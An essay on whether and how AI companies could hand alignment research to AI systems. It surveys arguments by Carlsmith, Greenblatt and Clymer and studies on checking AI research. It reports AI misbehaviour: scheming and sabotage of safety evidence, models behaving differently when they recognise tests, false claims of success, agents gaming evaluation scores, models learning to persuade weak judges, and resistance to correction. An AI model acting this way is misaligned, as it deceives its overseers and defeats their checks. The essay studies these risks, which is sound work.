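Banning an AI from acting on its plans is worthwhile because the ban is easy to impose and prevents the simplest accidents. On its own, the ban protects people only as well as they understand what they are about to do, so it can be quite effective for an experiment and nearly useless for a strategy. Limits on the AI's capability protect people more reliably, but they stop working when someone builds a stronger system.

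When people use AI for alignment research today, the narrow scope of their questions is mainly what protects them. A small question gives the AI less to search through, and people can usually test the answer before much depends on it. Narrow scope also distinguishes bounded advice from an autonomous plan delivered as a document.

How far people can safely widen the scope depends on how they select the answers, and training makes it difficult to select them well. If developers reward plans for being effective, they may get effective plans with terrible side effects. If they reward only plans that look acceptable, they also reward plans that fool reviewers, which is the problem that critics of Leike's proposal raised. Ngo raised it too, but Yudkowsky thought a powerful planner would be dangerous even if developers solved it.

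A company can undo its own precautions in the same way, without training anything. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that developers could have an AI keep proposing ideas until one is too complicated for them to find the flaw. Suppose every plan an AI produces has a serious flaw, and reviewers catch the flaw 95% of the time. If the company asks for one plan, there is a 5% chance that a flawed plan gets through. If it rejects each plan whose flaw it finds and asks again, up to 20 times, and the reviewers' chance of a mistake is independent each time, the probability is

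1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

The reviewers are just as careful on the twentieth plan as on the first. A company could avoid much of this risk by deciding beforehand how many plans to look at and showing reviewers the rejected ones. After seeing a dozen seriously flawed plans, the reviewers would have good reason to distrust the thirteenth, even if they could find nothing wrong with it.

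## The case for delegating more than advice

If people check every answer an AI gives, research can go no faster than they can check. A company might accept this for its safety research and then find that its work on making AI more capable, which needs less checking, has moved far ahead. Carlsmith counts this among the most frightening ways for AI development to go, and it is one of his main reasons for wanting AI systems to do a great deal of the safety research.

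### Two feedback loops

In what Carlsmith calls the capabilities feedback loop, developers use AI systems to build more capable ones, which then help build the next. In the safety feedback loop, developers use AI systems they can already run safely to prepare for stronger ones. This might mean learning to make a stronger system safe, to judge the danger it poses, or to hold back from building it. The safety loop can therefore protect people by keeping ahead of the capabilities loop or by slowing it down.

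Carlsmith's argument has four steps:

1. AI labour will greatly speed up work on capabilities.
2. Safety research that depends on slow, scarce human labour will not speed up nearly as much.
3. So unless safety turns out to need little work, AI systems will soon become more capable than developers know how to make safe.
4. To avoid this, developers must use AI labour for safety too, or hold capabilities back while people do the work.

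Suppose a company has 95 researchers working on capabilities and five on safety, and AI lets a researcher do the work of 20. If only the capabilities team uses AI, it does the work of 1,900 people against the safety team's five, a ratio of 380 to 1. If both teams use it, the ratio stays at 19 to 1, though that might still be too little safety research.

Some people reject the last step because they expect AI labour to remain unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's work, doubt that ordinary human researchers can make that progress either, so they would want a long global pause while scientists found ways to enhance human abilities, for instance by running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Carlsmith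 is open to this but doubts that governments and companies would hold back long enough. He thinks refusing AI's help now would mean giving up "the most powerful tool in the toolbox", which he says is also the most dangerous.

The argument supports using AI labour, which includes bounded advice. A case for delegating more than advice must also show that checked advice would be too slow or too limited.

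### An expert-level researcher before a superintelligent one

Carlsmith would ask how hard it is to build an alignment MVP, the expert-level AI researcher Leike proposed in 2022. He thinks people have often asked the wrong question about alignment when they asked how hard it would be for human researchers to align a superintelligent AI by themselves. Building an MVP is "at least no harder" than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP.

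Carlsmith points out that people already think this way about capabilities. They expect AI to take over more and more of the engineering until it can finish building superintelligence, and hardly anyone expects human engineers to build it directly.

The claim that an MVP is no harder is nearly true by definition, so it doesn't prove much. Developers need an MVP to be much easier. Carlsmith believes it is, but acknowledges that others disagree. Yudkowsky, for one, thinks that an AI able to do the research would already be dangerous. An MVP might also arrive too late, or its company might give it too little computing power. Even unlimited expert-level research might not be enough.

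Carlsmith expects that developers will at some point have an AI with the necessary ability. An AI capable of escaping human control would probably be capable of expert alignment research too, and would eventually need to do some to align its own successors. The harder task is getting the AI to do this research safely for people. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of good work to train an AI on and few experts to grade its attempts. But even if the AI's research falls short of an MVP, it could produce evidence that the next system is dangerous and help persuade people not to build it.

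### When people can check a tenth of the work

An alignment MVP can still work under human supervision, so Carlsmith's argument does not require hand-off. But supervision takes time and could significantly slow the MVP's work.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 safety results a month and its reviewers can check 100 of them. If the company uses only checked work, 900 results go unused each month. A year later the agents produce 10,000 results a month, but the reviewers still check only 100, so the share checked has fallen from 10% to 1% and the company's safety research progresses no faster than before. Meanwhile, a capabilities team whose results come with a reliable automatic score might use nearly all of them.

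The same limit appears if people have to do a fixed share of each project. Computer scientists call the relevant formula Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original work that people must still do, and *s* is how many times faster AI does the rest. If people must do 10%, an AI that works 20 times as fast speeds up the whole project 6.9 times, and one that works 500 times as fast speeds it up 9.8 times. No AI, however fast, could speed it up more than ten times.

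Whether the company should use the unchecked results depends on how many are sound and how much harm the unsound ones do. Suppose the reviewers never make a mistake and the company discards any result they find unsound. Checked work alone then gives the company 60 useful results a month if 60% of results are sound, and 90 if 90% are. The table shows what the company gets if it also uses the 900 unchecked results, after subtracting the harm from the unsound ones.

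| Harm done by one unsound result | Net progress if 60% are sound | Net progress if 90% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Half the benefit of a sound one | 420 | 855 |
| Equal to the benefit of a sound one | 240 | 810 |
| Twice the benefit | −120 | 720 |
| Ten times the benefit | −3,000 | 0 |

A rule that allows only checked AI work makes sense when mistakes do serious harm, as with the premises of a safety case. When mistakes do little harm, as with ideas for experiments, the rule excludes a lot of useful work.

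Reviewers can also estimate how much of the work they don't check is unsound. If they choose their 100 results at random and find every one sound, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the results are unsound. That may be good enough for routine work, but the estimate doesn't account for faults the reviewers cannot recognise.

Human review can keep up with a large amount of AI output when the work is easy to test. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it. But nobody can test a strategy for aligning a superintelligent AI by running it, as a programmer can with code. For such work, people might have to choose between slow progress and deferring to AI.

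### Deferring in a rush

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he thinks that a developer in a great hurry, with no way to get more time, should probably defer fully to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires. He says he does not argue for this claim in the essay, which is mostly about how to make deference go better.

Greenblatt gives several reasons for staying near the minimum capability. More capable AIs are more likely to be scheming and are harder to oversee. An AI only as clever as a top human expert might still work more than 30 times as quickly. People would need at least a few months to make deference safe, so Greenblatt thinks a cleverer AI that then worked 500 times faster than a person, instead of 20 times, would save little time overall. The first AIs could also decide for themselves whether to build and trust a more capable one, after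 studying the question for longer than people could.

Greenblatt hopes these first AIs would not have to be perfect. He describes a **basin of good deference**, in which an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that its successors are more so. To see why the starting point matters, suppose the first AI gets 10% of important judgements wrong. If each generation halves the error rate, it falls to about 0.3% after five generations. If each generation instead raises it by a fifth, it reaches about 25%.

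Nobody has shown that such a basin exists. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it does, but he says it is unclear how it would work or how easily developers could get an AI into it. A reader of Michael Dickens's essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that an AI that wants people to flourish will try to correct its mistakes about how to help them, but not a mistaken idea of flourishing itself. If training has given it a slightly wrong idea, it will get better at pursuing that idea and may resist correction. This objection applies less to Greenblatt's version because he wants the AIs to stay open to correction by people, though training would have to get that aim right too.

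Staying in the basin would take extra effort, which Greenblatt calls a tax. If a developer uses 1,000 hours of computing to make its next AI more capable and another 300 to keep it safe to defer to, the tax is 30%. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible, or the safety work could take ten times as much effort as the capabilities work. In practice, the extra work uses up a developer's lead over less careful rivals. The AIs might lengthen that lead by negotiating with other countries or sabotaging their projects, arguing for new policies, or publishing alignment methods that rivals could use.

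Greenblatt guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He sets aside scheming for most of the essay and assumes that developers have dealt with other reasons why tests might mislead them. If a developer had only a 50% chance of making a good start, and no chance of success without one, the overall chance would be about 45%.

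Greenblatt himself warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and says that buying more time would be much better. People probably won't know how large a lead the AIs need, and "slightly above the minimum" may not be a safe level. Strategy and conceptual research offer little data to learn from, so an AI might have to learn as efficiently as the best human experts. If it did that while training on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, it might quickly become generally much more capable than people.

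Greenblatt also warns that a company may use safety as an excuse to keep making its AI more capable, or may keep building more powerful systems while putting off preparations for deference because deference sounds frightening. A company might even defer to a well-aligned AI and then ignore its advice to slow down. For example, its leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance with no takeover risk.

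A comment in the discussion of *Types of handoff to AIs* goes further, arguing that people may be right to give up control even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. This may be correct in an emergency, but a company can help create the emergency through its own choices. If it uses its whole lead to advance capabilities and then says it has no time to check its AI's research, it has a reason to defer to the AI, but it is partly responsible for the lack of time.

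### Capability and trust

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer compares deference with the human oversight it would replace, not with perfect safety. He imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks, or 5,000 working days of research, every day. A person who still has to press "approve" could not follow that much work. Human overseers also make mistakes and leak secrets, and some might tamper with the training data. Clymer therefore thinks removing them could sometimes make development safer.

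He proposes two conditions under which it would. The capability condition requires the AI to be better than the people it replaces at everything relevant to the task. The trust condition requires the AI to be about as safe as it appears and to remain, until the task is finished, at least as safe as those people would be.

Clymer expects the capability condition to be easier to check, since developers can assess an AI much as they assess an employee. They could work with it for several months, try hard to make it fail, and see whether its judgement was consistently better than their own. They could also remove all 2024 AI safety research from its training data and ask it to rediscover the results. This test is clever, but it covers only problems that people have already solved, so an AI could do well on it and still be bad at recognising when nobody yet has the right approach.

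For the trust condition, Clymer offers four arguments that a developer could combine.

| Argument for trust | Evidence a developer might offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is roughly aligned and will stay that way | It behaves well in demanding tests, shows no sign of faking, and its copies question one another for signs of change | The task may differ from the tests |
| The AI could not break out of automatic safeguards | In trials, agents told to misbehave fail to do so without setting off an alarm | Copies of one model may coordinate easily |
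| More human research would not change the verdict | AI agents that imitate human researchers do years of work on whether to trust the AI, and people inspect samples of it | The imitations may not be faithful |
| The AI has good reasons to behave | It can earn a share of the company, or payment for reporting other agents | A misaligned AI may not want what people offer |

The second argument is an analogy with dictatorships. Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power in Romania for most of the 1980s, although much of the public and the army hated him, because everyone who wanted him gone would have had to act together. Clymer hopes that a group of misaligned agents would find it just as hard to coordinate. He regards such safeguards as a backup and would much rather rely on alignment. An AI set on sabotaging the research would endanger any of these arrangements, since it would try to produce the evidence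 that developers were looking for.

A reader found a different gap in the first argument. A sincerely kind musician put in charge of a country's economy could still ruin it, because managing an economy takes skills that being kind to friends does not. Similarly, an AI could be honest and well-meaning in every test and still make terrible decisions about its successor. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that the AI was as skilled as top human experts, and that it would be following instructions rather than settling new moral questions. But an AI that makes almost every decision about its successor will sometimes have to interpret those instructions in situations nobody foresaw.

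Yudkowsky asked Clymer a more basic question: how can people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones train an AI whose arguments deserve their trust? He gave the example of a foundation that runs essay contests on what it is getting wrong about AI. The judges always give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on those judgements would learn to be reassuring.

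Clymer answered that developers could train an AI to revise its views as careful people do when they get new evidence, rather than to repeat the developers' present opinions. They could also proceed in small steps. An AI that faithfully imitated three months of a researcher's work would help build one that could do six months of work, and eight such doublings would reach 64 years. Critics objected that a team with three months can't always do what one person does in six, because some work has to happen in order. They also objected that a system made of safe parts is not always safe. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best, and said he had described it only to show how a series of hand-offs might remain safe.

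Clymer calls this kind of delegation "passing the buck". A reader disliked the name because the phrase usually means avoiding responsibility, and Clymer agreed that he had not intended that meaning. A company that met both conditions would still be accountable to the people at risk for its choice to delegate.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

The case for deferring to AI systems when time is short assumes that time will be short, and the evidence for this is mixed. At a workshop in July 2025, experts disagreed about where the use of AI in AI research would lead. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see it as a sign of fully automated research and very rapid progress, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

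More than a year later, Google DeepMind gave support to both views within two months. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were being automated, but people remained involved. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI systems were helping researchers design, train and debug their successors.

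The two statements may be compatible. AI can do much useful work on a new model without making the whole process much faster, particularly if the slowest steps still depend on people or scarce computing power. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited AI's help with a faster release schedule and better models, but he did not say that the process could run on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants that balanced speed and depth differently, so they do not represent four generations of progress.

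Public results do not settle the matter either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found appreciable acceleration in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but not in algorithmic optimisation, the search for more efficient ways to compute things. This puzzled METR because a team had reported in January that a simple AI method improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried. AI companies have also announced efficiency gains from their own tools. Since companies often keep such gains to themselves, the public record could miss much of the acceleration. Acceleration may be further along at Anthropic, where METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

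If research speeds up only gradually, people will have more time to check what AI systems produce, so the case for full deference will be weaker. Carlsmith's argument for using AI labour on safety would weaken less, because preparing for a sudden acceleration would still make sense.

### Whether companies would spend AI labour on safety

Even a sound plan for delegating alignment research fails if companies use their AI systems for other work. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, Dickens observes that these companies already employ many human researchers but have only a small share of them work on alignment. He expects them to treat human-level AI the same way. A leading company will have a competitor a few months behind it, and will say that it has to keep improving its models.

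Companies could reply that today's models are not very dangerous and they will change their priorities when the danger is closer. Dickens would find this more believable if they already put safety ahead of capabilities. There is some support for his doubt, as people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it never received anything close to the computing power the company had promised.

A commenter replying below the essay questions whether companies need to change their priorities at all. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still spends 5% when it has human-level AI, its alignment researchers will become more capable at the same time as its models do. The commenter suggests that alignment might even gain more from automation than capabilities research would. Alignment seems to be limited more by a shortage of researchers than of computing power, and some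 of it is pure theory that requires no computing. A single solution might also work for all later systems, while capabilities research has to keep finding better algorithms.

These reasons are plausible, but a constant 5% is enough only if alignment doesn't get harder faster than AI gets better at it. The shortage of researchers could also become a shortage of reviewers, leaving most of the extra AI labour's output unchecked. And agents need computing power, so a company that gives its safety researchers thousands of AI assistants has to take that power from its products or its next model.

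Carlsmith sees another reason for hope in companies' commercial motive to solve part of the problem. To automate capabilities research and other sciences, they also need to evaluate AI work they can't easily check. He warns that they might not solve this until most of the time for alignment research has passed. They also have less reason to solve the parts that matter only for alignment, such as judging conceptual arguments about a system that nobody has built.

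### Buying time instead

If people could slow down the development of more capable AI, they could check more of the research and defer to AI less. Carlsmith and Greenblatt both want a slowdown, but neither sees it as a substitute for using AI labour. They differ from supporters of an immediate long pause mainly over when to use whatever time people can get.

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety research but unable to disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them. Pausing for a year within the sweet spot could give people many years' worth of AI research, whereas pausing for a year before it would give them a year of mostly human research. Better safeguards would widen the sweet spot by letting people safely use more capable systems. Greenblatt similarly thinks that a developer with only a little time to spare should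 spend more of it working with the most capable AI it can make reasonably safe. With decades to spare, he would slow down the whole process or pause much earlier.

A pause in the sweet spot has its own dangers. The AI systems would be close to being able to overpower people, perhaps held back only by the safeguards, and anyone who ended the pause could use the systems to advance capabilities very quickly. Carlsmith also accepts that people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race close to disaster and stop at the last moment, because the race creates momentum and the people in charge may not stop in time.

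Dickens's essay on the steam engine describes a steam-powered vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. It had no brakes, which earlier steam pumps had never needed, and Cugnot is said to have driven it into a wall. The fault was easy to fix once somebody had seen it. Dickens fears that a company could know how to align a superintelligent AI, or be one small correction away from knowing, and still fail because it was hurrying to beat a competitor. A commenter thought he had overlooked the main reasons for hope in having AI do the research, and said that an unacceptably high risk, which the commenter accepted, was very different from evidence that the plan would probably fail.

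The person who defended a constant 5% share thought that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would "massively improve the situation", but considered it unlikely. Leaders of the main AI companies have since called for a slower pace, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation to enforce one. Carlsmith notes that slowing down early may not use up people's willingness to do it again, and could make later pauses easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and set up ways to check compliance. A short delay now would also be some evidence that companies could manage a longer one when they had more to lose by waiting.

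## Checking the research that AI systems produce

If companies do slow down, they could spend much of the extra time checking what their AI systems have produced. Suppose a research agent reports a training method that makes models more honest about failure. When given coding tasks that nobody could complete, a model trained in the usual way falsely claims success 12% of the time, and a model trained by the new method does so 3% of the time. A company that wants to rely on this result could check it in five steps, the first of which comes before the agent starts work:

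1. People fix the question and the measure.
2. The agent records its method and its prediction before the experiment.
3. A separate evaluator tests the method on tasks the agent has never seen.
4. Another team, or a differently trained model, replicates the result.
5. People judge what the result implies.

### Before the experiment

People first decide what counts as a false claim of success and which tasks to use, and it is hard to do this without leaving the agent a shortcut. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a test in which a model had to say whether code was correct. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that guessing "incorrect" on the hard problems would not help. But they had collected the solutions from several models, and an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model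 and which models were usually right. Limiting how often the agents could submit work for a score stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents chose their submissions more carefully.

Recording a prediction makes it harder to change the question afterwards. If the rate of false claims had not fallen, the agent might instead have reported that the model's apologies had become more detailed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns about this kind of switching in studies that use AI agents as subjects. It also warns about stopping an experiment when the numbers look good and reporting only favourable results. An agent that runs experiments could do any of these things too.

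In the August 2026 experiment, Chen and colleagues tied each approval to the exact code an agent had submitted. If the agent edited the code, it needed a new approval before the evaluator would score it. This held the agent to its approved method but not to an expected result. If the agent also had to predict that false claims would fall below 5%, even on tasks unlike those in training, the experiment would also test its explanation of why the method works.

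Predictions can test the human experts too. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. They predicted the results of 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time. They did no better when they were confident, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Alignment researchers may be better at predicting their own experiments, but a company would have to record their predictions to find out.

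### Held-out tests and replication

The unseen tasks in the third step should differ in kind from the ones the agent worked on. Wen and colleagues' agents developed two methods using people's preferences between chat replies, and the researchers then tried both methods on mathematics and code. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. The score improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance, though they suspect they did not adapt the method well enough.

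Even a very different set of tasks may not be enough if the model recognises them as tests. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In the example, the model may have learned that an impossible coding task is probably a test. It would then behave honestly on new impossible tasks but still make false claims to customers.

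Replicating research may soon take little effort. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a model trained to reproduce published papers. On papers from fields outside its training, it did better than the general-purpose agents Claude and Codex on 60% of tasks. The result can also depend on which model does the replication. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), models from two companies reanalysed the same ten papers and reached the same view of the published conclusion on six. The disagreements on the other four are useful because they show which conclusions may depend on who does the analysis.

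Agreement is weaker evidence if the replicator copies the original mistake. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) includes a scoring rule that counted every answer it could not parse as an "A". This badly distorted some of the results, and the replication reproduced the distortion, so it would have seemed to confirm them. In the honesty example, the scoring program might miss vaguely worded false claims. A team that reused the program would also get 3%, so it should write its own from the definition that people fixed at the start.

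Anyone checking the work also needs more than the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of AI research with hidden faults in its methods. Auditing the manuscripts alone gave the right verdict 53.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding files from the research process raised accuracy to 81.5%.

A second reviewer helps, but perhaps not because it is a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

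If the honesty result passes all these checks, the company knows that the method reduces false claims on several kinds of task. It still has to decide whether to put more trust in a safety report by a model trained this way. Experts often disagree even about simpler judgements. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared two AI-written research reports. Two people who saw the same pair preferred the same report 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

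### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to get reliable work from an AI on tasks that people judge badly. One is to train it on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, meaning that the skill carries over to the harder ones. For example, people may be unable to grade an AI's design for an experiment that would reveal whether a model is honest, but they can grade its predictions of how models will score on existing honesty tests, because they can run the tests. An AI that learned to predict the scores well might have learned what makes models lie, which would help it design the experiment.

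The system might also have learned only the quirks of the existing tests. People can't find out whether it has by grading its designs, because they judge such designs badly. Some people hope that training on more and more tasks that can be checked will eventually improve performance on the rest, and they point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models to write well directly.

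Experiments on questions with known answers give limited support to this hope. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of models to sort six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The training helped less as the gap between levels widened, and sometimes a model did worse than it had without the training. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems helped with harder ones of the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit nearly disappeared or became negative, although a specially designed two-stage training method restored much of it. Designing an honesty experiment differs from predicting a score in both form and difficulty.

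Developers could measure whether a skill carries over by having the AI judge research that people finished after its training cutoff. Like Clymer's test, in which an AI tries to rediscover recent results, this covers only problems that people have already solved.

### A debate about the honesty result

The other approach, scalable oversight, tries to improve people's judgements. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for flaws. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a format with a solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal. A debate about the honesty result might go as follows.

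The first AI claims that the new training made the model more honest, and cites the fall from 12% to 3%. Its opponent has read the test records and objects that nearly all the tasks contain the phrase "grading script", which also appears throughout the training data. The model may have learned to be careful when it sees that phrase. In the tasks without the phrase, the model still made false claims 11% of the time.

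In its rebuttal, the first AI points out that only 18 tasks lacked the phrase, so the 11% rate comes from just two false claims. If the true rate were 3%, two or more false claims in 18 tasks would still happen about 10% of the time. The judge can follow this without reading the thousands of records, and can see that neither side has settled the matter. She asks for 500 of the tasks to be rerun without the phrase. If the rate stays near 3%, the objection fails, and if it returns to 12%, the original claim fails.

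The debate turned a broad question about honesty into a narrow one that an experiment could answer. The debate would not have helped if both AIs had missed the repeated phrase, which is more likely if they are copies of the same model. Some disputes also don't end in an experiment. If the opponent had argued that impossible coding tasks are a poor guide to how a model would report on its own successor, the judge would have had to decide how relevant those tasks are.

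Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in decomposition, which splits a hard question into smaller ones for people to answer separately. Some of these will still call for judgement, such as how much people can learn about a stronger model from an experiment on a weaker one. Splitting helps as long as people answer each part better than they would have answered the whole. They then have to combine the answers. In a proof, each step either holds or doesn't, but an overall safety assessment combines probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate and decomposition have no satisfactory way to handle this.

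### How well debate has worked

The largest recent test with human judges gives some support for debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the false statement half the time.

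| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did. But guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for a safety decision. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than judges who were wrong corrected theirs.

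Style can also influence a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra jargon, greater length, faulty logic or repeated appeals to an early claim. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study included only debates in which the change of style swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, though an AI trained to win debates might find more effective tricks.

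Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did train a model this way. It solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge, so that its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

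(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. The critic had to be restrained, though. In early trials its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem, but it might leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw in a research programme.

All three experiments used questions with known answers. Supervisors of a very capable AI would often lack such answers, and the gap in ability between them and the AI would be larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

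### Condensing a body of research

Even people who can check one result carefully can't check thousands. Bowkis and colleagues propose **compactification**, in which an AI periodically condenses a large body of research into a few new results that people can examine, rather than choosing the best existing papers. For example, the AI might design one experiment whose outcome captures the findings of 50 earlier ones, and people could then run it themselves.

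To score the condensed version, developers would give it to a separate AI that has not seen the original research and ask it to predict the original conclusions. Suppose 1,000 papers contain 400 findings about when models make false claims, and the separate AI predicts 220 (55%) correctly without help and 340 (85%) after reading five condensed studies. The five studies would then contain much of what the papers found. Developers could reward the first AI for raising this score.

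A high score would mean that the condensed studies represent the research well, but the research could still be wrong. If the 1,000 papers share a mistake, the best summary will reproduce it, although people are more likely to notice it in five studies than in all 1,000 papers. The score could also hide rare but important results. If 392 findings are reassuring and eight show a serious failure, an AI that always predicts a reassuring finding will be right 98% of the time. Developers would have to give the eight much more weight, which requires knowing which findings matter most. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification as an idea for future research and give no experimental results.

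### Planted errors

A company can test its reviewers by planting errors in research and counting how many they find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that they might not have. An AI's safety report could similarly mislead people by leaving out a failed test.

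The number of planted errors that reviewers find can also be used to estimate how many real ones they miss. Suppose a company plants 40 errors in a collection of AI-written papers. Its reviewers find 28 of them, along with 14 real errors that nobody had planted. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, then

share found = 28 / 40 = 70%

real errors = 14 / 0.70 = 20

and they have missed six. Forty planted errors is a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, which would mean between 17 and 26 real errors.

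More importantly, the estimate is probably too optimistic because real errors are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. Whoever plants an error knows what is wrong, but the AI that wrote the paper missed the real errors. Training the AI for approval may also have left mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Litvak had to plant subtler errors after the AI systems found nearly all of his first set. If the company's reviewers find real errors only half as often as planted ones, the 14 they found imply 40 real errors, of which they missed 26.

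Litvak considers estimating each type of error separately, but notes that this fails for types that no system can catch. If reviewers find none of the planted omissions, the formula divides by zero and can't estimate the number of real omissions.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest making the test harder by having one AI hide errors throughout a body of research while people search for them with AI help. This would show which deliberate errors get past reviewers, though an AI can't plant a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one. False alarms also matter, because somebody at the company would have to sort through them. Litvak's best system found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and he did not measure how many of its other comments were correct.

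Despite these problems, planted errors are a good way to notice when reviewers are getting worse. If reviewers found 70% of the planted errors last year and find 50% of a similar set now, the company has a reason to slow down, even if it doesn't know how many real errors there are.

### Why teams of agents check less

Companies will probably give much of this checking to AI agents, which often work in teams. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

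In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but one to five points for two other models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

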